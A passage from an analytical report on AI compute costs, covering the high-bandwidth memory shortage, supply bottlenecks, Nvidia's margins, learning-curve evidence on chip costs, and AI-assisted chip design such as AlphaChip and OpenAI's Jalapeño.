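The H200 has the same processor and peak speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs about $900. On the implied prices of 28 November, the H200 rented for $3.93 an hour more than the H100, enough to cover that cost in ten days. On Sarı's posted prices, the difference is only $0.69 an hour, which covers it in eight weeks. On either set of prices, the extra memory was worth far more to users than it had cost Nvidia.

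Epoch AI reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron increased their combined sales of high-bandwidth memory from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. They make it in the same kind of factories as standard DRAM, the working memory in computers, but each gigabyte takes up roughly three times as much wafer area. When they shift production to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, they therefore lose about three gigabytes of standard DRAM for each gigabyte they gain.

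This spread the shortage to the rest of the electronics industry. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM in early 2026 were four to five times as high as a year before. By July, DRAM cost ten times as much as a year earlier, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, and SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by much more than the additional memory cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped their purchases, which kept chips out of the rental market and pushed rents even higher.

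Nvidia's list prices rose too. Its RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and later for $16,000, an 87% increase, according to The New Indian Express.

SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire memory output for 2026. In December 2025, Micron told investors that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026 and could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several key customers. The research firm TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2027, The New Indian Express reports. New factories will take about that long to help. In late 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open another large production line in South Korea in 2028.

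Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, since the prediction encourages customers to sign long contracts. They also have a reason to expand slowly, because memory prices have crashed after earlier booms and a factory that opens after a boom may never earn back its cost.

### From packaging to power

Memory is one of several steps that could limit the supply of AI chips. The capacity figures for the first three rows below are Epoch AI's, and the lead times are approximate:

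| Step | Suppliers | Capacity | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Two to three years for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | One to two years |
| Leading-edge wafers (3 and 5 nm) | TSMC, with about 90% | 976,000 from TSMC in the last quarter of 2025 | Two to four years for a new fab |
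| EUV machines | ASML, with optics only from Zeiss | 44 machines sold in 2024 | More than a year from order to delivery |
| Large transformers | Several | Varies by region | Two to four years |
| Grid connections | The local utility | Varies by region | Up to seven years in northern Virginia |

Packaging was the most constrained step in 2023, when TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS method. It has since expanded faster than any other step in the table. At the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, capacity grew about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. Analysts expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, a rise of 43%. Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production because it uses coarser patterns and doesn't need EUV machines.

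Wafer supply grows more slowly. Epoch's estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 2.2 million wafers of the 3 and 5 nanometre generations in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. SemiAnalysis was already warning of a shortage at 3 nanometres in early 2026. AI companies have some protection from a shortage because they can afford to pay more than the phone and computer makers that use many of the same wafers. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, the dies in a B200 would cost another $900, less than 3% of the chip's selling price.

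AI chip companies can grow by outbidding phone makers for wafers only until AI chips use most of them. After that, growth requires new fabs and more EUV machines. Zeiss makes the mirrors for all of these machines, and the mirrors take months to polish and coat, so ASML cannot expand EUV production faster than Zeiss expands mirror production. Both companies started preparing years ago, and in 2022 ASML announced plans to make as many as 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, about twice as many as it sold in 2024. If it can reach that rate, fabs are more likely than EUV machines to limit growth first.

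The time it takes to build a fab depends heavily on the country. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A comparable fab in Taiwan can be ready in about two years. If TSMC expands in response to the unusually high profits of 2026, it will therefore produce few additional wafers before 2028 or 2029.

Finished chips also need a data centre with power. Transformers, generators and turbines are a small part of a data centre's cost, but the site earns nothing without them. If the chips for a one-gigawatt site arrive three months before the power does, the delay costs the owner $1.8 billion in interest and depreciation at Epoch AI's prices, about as much as Bernstein estimates for all the site's transformers. Owners will therefore pay high prices for gas turbines, batteries or an existing connection. SemiAnalysis lists turbines and data-centre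 space among the items that became more expensive in early 2026.

### Materials that cost little and can stop production

The same reasoning applies to materials. If the $30 of blank wafers in a B200 became a hundred times as expensive, the chip would cost about $3,000 more, less than a tenth of its selling price, and buyers would probably pay it. Even a very large increase in the price of a minor material would have little effect on the price of compute. Running out of the material is a greater danger, because a fab cannot finish the chip without it.

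Most of the world's purest natural quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers use it to make crucibles for melting silicon to grow crystals. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area and stopped both mining companies there. They resumed within weeks, and customers had stocks, so chip production continued. Synthetic quartz can replace the natural kind at a higher price, but its makers would need time to produce enough.

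China refines almost all of the world's new gallium. It banned exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would mainly affect the parts around them, such as the lasers in optical network links and some power converters. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, so other countries could recover it from their own refineries if they built the equipment.

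Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. It comes mostly from natural gas fields in the United States and Qatar, and it is hard to store for long because it escapes from containers and boils off when liquid. Fabs can recycle much of what they use and could outbid most other buyers, such as makers of party balloons. A shortage of any of the three materials is therefore more likely to interrupt production for weeks or months than to cause a lasting rise in the price of compute.

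### Nvidia's margin and its rivals

Buyers accept Nvidia's 82% gross margin on a B200 because they compare the price with what the chip can earn. They have also built much of their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite or retest it to use another company's chips. Few rivals can match Nvidia's networking equipment, which lets thousands of its chips work as one machine.

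Google and Amazon avoid most of this margin by designing their own chips. Google's TPU v6e has a 2.5-fold advantage per dollar over Nvidia's B200 when it is priced at what Google pays for it, as Epoch AI does. To match that, Nvidia would have to cut the B200's price by 60%, from $35,000 to $14,000, and would still earn a gross margin of 54%. A competitor would probably not push the B200's price that low, because it needs to make a profit too.

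Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects these sales to reach $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, EconoTimes reports. The 2027 figure is about a third of companies' annualized spending on all AI chips in late 2025. If the forecast is right, the largest buyers will have a serious alternative to Nvidia.

However, competition may do little for users while memory and wafers are scarce. Google's chips need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's, from the same three companies, and TSMC makes the processors for both. Each Google TPU may therefore mean one fewer Nvidia chip. If the total amount of computing stays the same, so does the rent that users are willing to pay. A lower chip price would then increase the profits of cloud companies, and bidding for memory would increase those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Users gain only when someone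 can add capacity in response to those profits, so the end of the memory shortage matters as much as the quality of Google's chips.

### How far prices could fall without better technology

Margins set a limit on how much cheaper a B200 could get with the same design, factories and workers. The table assumes that its suppliers all earn a 60% gross margin today, as TSMC does, and shows what happens if this stays the same or falls to 40%:

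| Nvidia's gross margin | Price with suppliers' margins at 60% | Fall from $35,000 | Price with suppliers' margins at 40% | Fall from $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (its company average) | $23,700 | 32% | $15,800 | 55% |
| 50% | $12,800 | 63% | $8,500 | 76% |
| 30% | $9,100 | 74% | $6,100 | 83% |
| 0% | $6,400 | 82% | $4,300 | 88% |

The bottom row is unrealistic because gross margin also pays for chip design and software. A margin of 50% is more plausible under strong competition, and is roughly what AMD earns across its business. That margin would make the B200 2.7 times cheaper. At the 2023–2025 rate of 49% a year, hardware progress takes about two and a half years to give buyers a gain that large, but margins can be cut only once.

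The effect on the cost of running a data centre is smaller, because chips are only part of that cost. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.1 billion a year, based on Bernstein's estimates of capital cost and electricity and Epoch's yearly charges for equipment and buildings. Cutting the margin on the GPUs to 50% would reduce the yearly cost by 20%, and eliminating the margin would reduce it by 30%.

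Rents could fall further where they are far above the owner's costs. Owning and powering an H100-class chip costs about $2.60 per busy hour on the assumptions in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, close to the $2.74 that renters paid in October. But even if an H200 costs $3.50 an hour to own, competition among cloud companies could bring its rent down to that level, 46% below Ornn's $6.53. If the cost of ownership also fell by 20%, the rent would drop to $2.80, 57% below Ornn's figure.

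In a glut, rents could temporarily fall below these levels, because an owner who has already paid for a chip is better off renting it out at any price above its running costs than leaving it idle. For the H100 server in the same example, operations, hosting and electricity come to about 85 cents per busy hour, 69% less than the October rent. Nobody would buy new chips to rent out at 85 cents, though, so supply would stop growing and rents would recover once demand caught up.

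## How chip costs fall as production grows

Once profit margins can shrink no further, chip prices can fall only if costs do. One of the oldest explanations for why costs fall is that manufacturers get better at making something by making more of it. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. Economists call this Wright's law, the learning curve or the experience curve.

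### Two laws that fit the same data

Wright's law is:

**unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b**

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how quickly costs fall. If cumulative output doubles from x to 2x, the cost falls from a × x^−b to a × 2^−b × x^−b, so every doubling multiplies the cost by 2^−b. The learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^−b. If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%.

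Solar panels are a well-documented example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell from $106.09 per watt in 1976 to $0.377 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts. Capacity doubled 20.9 times and the price fell 281-fold. On these figures b is 0.39 and the learning rate is 24%. (The site itself gives 20%, an average from published studies.)

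Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In its general form, it relates cost to time:

**unit cost = B × e^(−mt)**

Here t is the number of years since the start, B is the initial cost and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.13, the cost falls 12% a year, regardless of how much the industry produces.

In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law become identical when output grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output x equals A × e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Then t = ln(x ÷ A) ÷ g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m ÷ g. As long as growth is steady, cost data cannot show which law holds.

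Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs when production growth changes. If a $1,000 chip has a learning rate of 20% and its cumulative output grows 50% a year, its cost falls 12% a year under either law. If cumulative output instead doubles every year, the chip costs $328 after five years under Wright's law and $521 under Moore's. A faster build-out by itself makes chips cheaper only under Wright's law. If annual output stopped growing after rising 50% a year, the next doubling of cumulative output would take three years and the one after that six, so the cost would fall more and more slowly under Wright's law.

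### The test on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws on 62 technologies from industries including chemicals, hardware and energy. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 consecutive years of production figures and inflation-adjusted unit costs (or prices, where costs were unavailable). They also tested four alternatives, including one in which cost depends only on annual output, as it would if economies of scale alone determined it.

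They tested the laws by hindcasting. For each possible starting year, they fitted each law to only the data up to that year, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, which gave them 37,745 errors.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all the laws, a typical forecast was wrong by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of almost 3 after twenty. The differences between the laws were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. The test favored Wright's law by using actual production figures for later years, which real forecasters wouldn't have.

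Sahal's identity explains the near-tie. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every industry, and the measured values of b were very close to m ÷ g. A law that combined time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The law based on annual output did only slightly worse over short periods, which suggests that scale accounts for a good part of the fall in costs.

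Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used much of the same data for 51 technologies and again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. Their estimates for individual products allow a separate look at hardware:

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative output | b as measured | b from Sahal's identity | Learning rate |
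|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 17% |
| Solar panels, for comparison | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |

Hardware costs fell much faster than those of most other products, but also less predictably. A ten-year forecast of DRAM costs, based on 37 years of data and the simplest formula for forecast errors, has a standard deviation of roughly a factor of four in either direction.

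Both studies probably make technology look more predictable than it is, because researchers took the data from whatever sources they could find, many of them earlier publications on learning curves. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) started with 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The hardware data are also too old to cover the process nodes TSMC uses for today's AI chips.

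### How engineers cut costs inside a fab

The most important thing to improve on a new process node is yield, the share of dies that work. Particles and small errors leave defects on every wafer. If the defects are scattered at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of dies with an area of 1 cm² work, which is about the size of a phone processor. Of dies as large as the B200's, at 8 cm², only 45% do. If engineers halve the number of defects, the yields rise to 95% and 67%. On a $17,000 wafer with room for 65 B200 dies, this lowers the cost of a good die from about $580 to $390. Large AI chips therefore benefit more from cleaner production than phone chips do. (Designers also rescue many flawed dies by switching off the broken parts, so actual yields can be higher than the formula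 gives.)

Improving yield can save only a limited amount. Going from 60% to 100% would save about $350 on the B200's two dies, or 5% of the chip's production cost. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a reported yield of 90% on the newest node. That is encouraging at this early stage, but it applies to SRAM, a simple and repetitive kind of memory circuit, and a large processor on the same node may have a much lower yield.

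Engineers also try to get more wafers out of the same machines by shortening the time each wafer spends in a machine or by raising uptime, the share of time the machines are working. When equipment makes up 70% of wafer cost, raising uptime from 75% to 90% makes each wafer about 12% cheaper.

Removing process steps saves machine time and leaves fewer chances for defects. If each step ruins one die in 2,000, about 61% of dies survive a thousand steps and 64% survive 900.

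Some of this learning depends on volume, because a rare fault may show up only after thousands of wafers. Learning also takes time, because a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to go through the fab, and engineers have to wait that long to see the full effect of a change, however many wafers they process. Much of the learning may also be lost when a new generation arrives. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that experience carried over from one generation of DRAM memory chips to the next in only two of the seven cases they studied.

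### More expensive fabs, machines and wafers

While engineers learn to use each process node better, the equipment for the next one gets more expensive. A leading-edge fab now costs $20–30 billion and an EUV machine about $200 million, according to 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The consultancy Simon-Kucher thinks Hyper-NA machines, a type of EUV machine expected in the early 2030s, could cost more than $700 million each.

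A more expensive machine can save money if it makes the same chip in fewer steps. Suppose a $200 million machine exposes 2,000 wafers a day for five years. The equipment cost is then about $55 per exposure. A $700 million machine working at the same speed costs about $190 per exposure, so each of its exposures must replace three or four on the cheaper machine to break even. It can replace fewer if the change also eliminates etching and deposition steps.

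The high fixed costs have driven most companies out of leading-edge manufacturing. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The remaining companies each gain experience faster, but they face less competition on price.

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. The 2 nanometre node entered mass production in late 2025, and press reports disagree about what it costs:

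| Process node | Reported price of a wafer |
|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | $18,000–20,000 |
| 2 nm | $30,000, or $22,000–24,000 |
| 1.6 or 1.4 nm | up to $45,000 |

The figures up to 3 nanometres come from HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. That article lists the $45,000 price for the 1.6 nanometre node, but TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) lists the same price for 1.4 nanometres. According to the industry portal Design & Reuse, TSMC planned to raise prices on its existing advanced nodes by 5–10% from 2026.

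### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Transistors get cheaper only if the number that fits on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's price. TSMC estimates that moving from 3 to 2 nanometres increases the transistor density of a typical chip by about 15%. If the price of a wafer rose from $20,000 to $30,000, each transistor would cost 30% more. Design & Reuse and Simon-Kucher both use these prices and conclude that the cost per transistor is now rising.

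But PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports that 2 nanometre wafers cost only 10% to 20% more than their predecessors. In that case, the cost per transistor would change by at most 4% in either direction. The claim of a historic reversal at this node therefore depends on which unconfirmed price is right.

Others think the decline ended long ago. According to 3DTested, an analysis by Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor has been flat since the 28 nanometre node, more than a decade ago. Nvidia's chips suggest a small improvement. Its largest 28 nanometre chip of 2015 had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres, while the B200 has 208 billion on about 1,600. The B200 therefore has roughly ten times as many transistors per square millimetre, on wafers that cost about 5.7 times as much. Before yield losses, a transistor became about 42% cheaper in nine years,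 or 6% a year. Even this is far slower than the 39% a year in the historical data.

The analysis firm Creative Strategies expects costs to rise. Its *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models large AI dies and estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to manufacture on TSMC's 5 nanometre node and about $11 on its 1.6 nanometre node. The firm is more confident that costs will rise than it is in the exact figures. The $5.40 estimate is plausible, since the B200's two dies work out at about $4.20 per billion transistors.

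Wafer prices can rise even when wafers don't cost more to make. TSMC may be charging more because it has few rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *Most Wafer Production Costs Fell in 2024* covers manufacturers from TSMC to makers of power chips, and found falling costs while TSMC's prices were rising. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Production Costs for Most Auto Chipmakers in 2025* shows that the decline did not last for most companies that supply the car industry.

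The dispute has a limited effect on the price of compute. The processor dies make up only 14% of the B200's production cost, so transistors that cost 30% more would raise that cost by about 4%. Blackwell chips also use nearly the same process node as the H100, so little of their large gain in performance per dollar came from cheaper transistors.

Memory matters more. The 38% learning rate for DRAM is encouraging over the long run, but prices still rose tenfold in the year to July 2026. At that learning rate, manufacturers would need almost five doublings of cumulative output to reverse the increase. Because the increase came from a shortage rather than higher production costs, new capacity will probably reverse much of it sooner.

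### Whether more production causes lower costs

Some people in the chip industry treat the learning curve as a reliable cause of progress. An essay in Scientific American described it as "as near a law of nature as exists in the world of technology manufacturing". It argued that the cost of a transistor or memory cell would keep falling as volume grew, whatever technology made this possible. One of its examples was 3D XPoint, a new kind of memory from Intel and Micron that was supposed to cut costs tenfold, but both companies had abandoned it by 2022.

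A learning curve can also appear in the data when manufacturers learn nothing from producing more. Suppose researchers double the number of transistors on a wafer every two years, and customers keep buying the same number of wafers at the same price. The output of transistors then doubles as their cost halves, which looks like a learning rate of 50%. More generally, if costs fall for outside reasons and the price elasticity of demand is ε, the estimated b will be about 1 ÷ ε. An elasticity of 1.17 could produce the transistor figures in the table of learning rates without any learning from production.

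Learning rates can be misleading when production grows slowly. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, milk has a b of 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83%, almost twice that of transistors. Nobody would expect doubling the number of cows to cut costs that much. The b is so high because it is the rate of improvement divided by the growth in production, and dairy farming improved by about 2% a year while milk production grew less than 1% a year.

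Chip makers have also spent more on research and built larger factories as output has grown. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005), a speaker from AMD attributed a decade of progress in microprocessors to better architecture, design software, fabrication technology, and equipment and materials. Cumulative output rose as all four improved, so the effect of output estimated from a learning curve includes their effects too.

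The best way to separate these causes is to study a case where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War, when military needs, rather than low costs, largely determined how much the government bought. Output also rose and then fell, which made it possible to distinguish the effect of experience from that of time. For example, Ford's production of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of work per car kept falling.

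The study used three datasets: 152 monthly series on labour productivity, the unit costs of more than 500 products, and price indices for ten categories of contracts. A general trend over time accounted for 33% of the cost decline in the first, 60% in the second and 54% in the third. The study attributed most of the rest to experience, and concluded that the trend and experience mattered about equally.

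This is good evidence that production itself can lower costs, but it may not apply well to chips. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, while chip makers introduce a new process every few years. Lafond and colleagues also lacked monthly research data on individual products, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may come from research. The result for contract prices is fragile, since the effect of experience disappears when each category is allowed its own time trend.

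If the equal split held for chips, a faster build-out would produce about half the extra savings that Wright's law predicts. In the earlier example, the $1,000 chip would cost about $413 after five years of annual doubling, compared with $328 if experience explained all of the fall in cost and $521 if it explained none.

For AI chips, the quarterly sales data suggest a fairly low learning rate. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the computing capacity sold per quarter grew about 40-fold, while the price per unit of performance fell by a factor of 2.5. If cumulative output grew as fast as quarterly sales, b was about 0.25 and the learning rate was 16%. This estimate is based on less than three years of prices, which include Nvidia's margin. The effect of volume alone is probably smaller, because better designs both increased the capacity sold and lowered its price.

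At a learning rate of 16%, cumulative output would have to grow about 9,000-fold for the price to fall another tenfold. If output grew at a steady rate, annual spending on AI chips would then be about 900 times its late-2025 level, or roughly $200 trillion, which is more than the output of the world economy. Most of a fall that large would therefore have to come from better chips, cheaper ways of making them or lower margins, rather than from producing more of the same chips.

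## Better chips through research, and what AI adds to it

Nvidia's fastest AI chip became about 5,000 times faster between 2012 and 2024. William Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke this gain down in a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026):

| Source of the gain | Increase in speed | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (from 32 bits to 4) | 32-fold | One or two more halvings |
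| More complex instructions | about 13-fold | About 10% |
| Better transistors | 3-fold | Continuing, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2-fold | Some, with difficulty |
| Two dies in one package | 2-fold | Yes, but each die adds to the cost |

Dally gave no figure for complex instructions, so the 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other four gains. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gave 12.5 for the chips up to the H100. The table describes speed per chip, but chips became much more expensive over these years.

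### Gains that designers can make only once

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Nvidia has now halved the length three times. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and Nvidia uses two methods to make them accurate enough. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which fits the available values to the group's range. The software also treats rare extreme numbers as if they were smaller, which leaves more of the 16 values for the range where most numbers lie. According to Dally, four bits with these methods are almost as accurate as six. He expects even shorter formats, but says the next steps will be harder than the early ones.

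Making instructions more complex can't save much more energy. On an older GPU, fetching and decoding an instruction took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the multiplication and addition it triggered took 1.5. Since 2017, a single instruction has been able to multiply two small matrices, which takes 128 operations. On current chips, fetching and decoding use about 11% as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating that overhead would save only a tenth of the total.

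Sparsity doubles the speed only if developers first set two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero, then retrain the model to make up for the lost weights. Skipping more than half of the weights is harder because it disrupts the regular patterns of calculation that make GPUs efficient, Dally said in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026).

The second die doubles the speed of what Nvidia calls one GPU, but it also doubles the silicon. Each Blackwell die is about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once, so designers can add silicon only by joining more dies. Joining dies can save on networking, but it doesn't make the silicon cheaper per operation.

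Designers can also take chip space from functions that AI doesn't need. The B300 does over 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the B200, and SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia did this by removing many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, and this change probably explains most of the difference. Nvidia can't repeat it many times, and it helps only users who use 4-bit arithmetic.

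### Gains that can continue

Dally measured the contribution of better transistors by their energy efficiency, which rose threefold between the 28 and 4 nanometre generations. This probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because transistor density rose about tenfold over roughly the same period, and designers needed the extra transistors to fit so many multipliers on a die. Still, a threefold gain over 12 years is less than 10% a year, and Dally expects diminishing returns from future process nodes.

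Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the computing speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years at a fixed precision, while the capacity and speed of their memory doubled only every four years. Nvidia's 2012 chip could read 250 gigabytes a second from memory, and the B300 can read 8,000, which is 32 times as much. Shorter numbers let a chip read more of them per second, since eight 4-bit numbers fit in the space of one 32-bit number. Even so, a chip that is 5,000 times faster has to use each number it reads in about 20 times as many calculations to avoid sitting idle while it waits for data.

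This is difficult when a model is writing an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the weights involved for each token. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight several times per read, but every user waits longer. Faster memory can therefore make answers cheaper even if the chip's peak speed stays the same.

Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. Computer Weekly reports that a 4-bit multiplication and addition uses about 10 femtojoules, while fetching the data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much. Most of that energy goes into carrying the data from the memory chip to the GPU. Nvidia is exploring stacking memory directly on top of the processor, which Dally expects to deliver about ten times the bandwidth for the same power. If it works, this could be one of the largest hardware gains still available,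 but memory is already the most expensive part of an AI chip, and stacking may make it more expensive.

### The research behind each doubling

Chip makers have kept up their pace of progress only by hiring many more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of transistor density with research effort, which they estimated by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain that rate as at the start. Output per researcher fell by about 7% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort roughly every decade to keep density growing at the same rate.

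Even so, research kept producing gains. Density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while effort doubled only about four times. The study also measured density alone, so it left out gains such as shorter number formats, which mattered more for AI. But if the effort needed for each doubling keeps rising, the industry will eventually run out of engineers or money. Designing a new GPU already takes Nvidia about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally. AI could keep progress going by doing some of this work.

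### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Engineers write a chip's design as code that describes its circuits. Software turns this code into a network of logic gates, and engineers then decide where everything goes on the die and how to connect it. They check at each stage that the design still does what it should.

Google's AlphaChip works on the layout, placing a chip's larger blocks, such as memories, one at a time. After the last one, it receives a score based on the length of the wires and how crowded they are. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that it took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months. Google has since used it on four generations of its TPU chips, according to Ricursive Intelligence (2026), the company Mirhoseini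 and Goldie later founded.

Other chip-design researchers disputed the result. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually produced better layouts. Igor Markov of the chip-design software company Synopsys argued that the *Nature* paper left out data that others needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

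Google's continued use of AlphaChip is evidence that it saves work, but doesn't prove that it beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't test those on Google's designs. The published gain is modest. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* cites a 6.2% reduction in wire length and notes that Google has said little about the effect on performance.

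### Other gains in chip design

AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, but did not say how much this saved. The gains Google measured were in software. A better way of assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and speeding up one routine by 23% shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

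Whenever Nvidia moves to a new process node, it has to redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers build everything else. This used to take eight people about ten months, but Nvidia's NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that the system receives a reward for each violation of the manufacturing rules it fixes and a small penalty for each step it takes. The 80 person-months saved are only about 0.2% of the 3,000 person-years that a new GPU requires. Another Nvidia system, PrefixRL, designs circuits for addition and similar operations. Dally called these circuits "bizarre" and said they were 20% to 30% better than human designs. A whole GPU improves by much less because these circuits are a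 small part of it.

The newest results come from general-purpose language models. OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip, by finding circuits that do the same work with less hardware. It estimates that these circuits reduced standard-cell area by 13% in one of the chip's main computing units and 10% in another. Its models also improved parts of AMD's main GPU design by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as a year's progress in less than five months. AMD verified gains below 10% in its next processor for ordinary computing.

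If the same methods made a B200's dies 13% smaller, they would save about $120, or 2% of the chip's production cost. Filling the freed space with more circuits would be more valuable, because the chip could then do up to 15% more arithmetic if its memory and power supply could keep up. That gain is about four months' progress at the recent pace of improvement in AI chips.

Shorter design times may matter more than smaller circuits. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about nine months to go from initial design to manufacturing, instead of the usual 18 to 24. It's unclear how much of the difference AI explains, since OpenAI's partner Broadcom has designed many such chips before. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie said Ricursive Intelligence wants to cut the time to about a week, which would make it worthwhile to design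 chips for much narrower purposes. Its software lays out a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reports that investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, when it had no product or public test results.

Several companies say their systems can already design a processor almost alone. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor's agent designed one in 12 hours from a 219-word description. But the processor was only about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011, and it existed only in simulation. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Architect Labs made a similar claim in August 2026 about a chip developed "almost entirely" by AI.

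AI agents do less well on harder tests. The best agent scored only 16.6% on a chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The three main suppliers of chip-design software also sell agents, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) notes that all their speed-up figures come from the suppliers or their customers.

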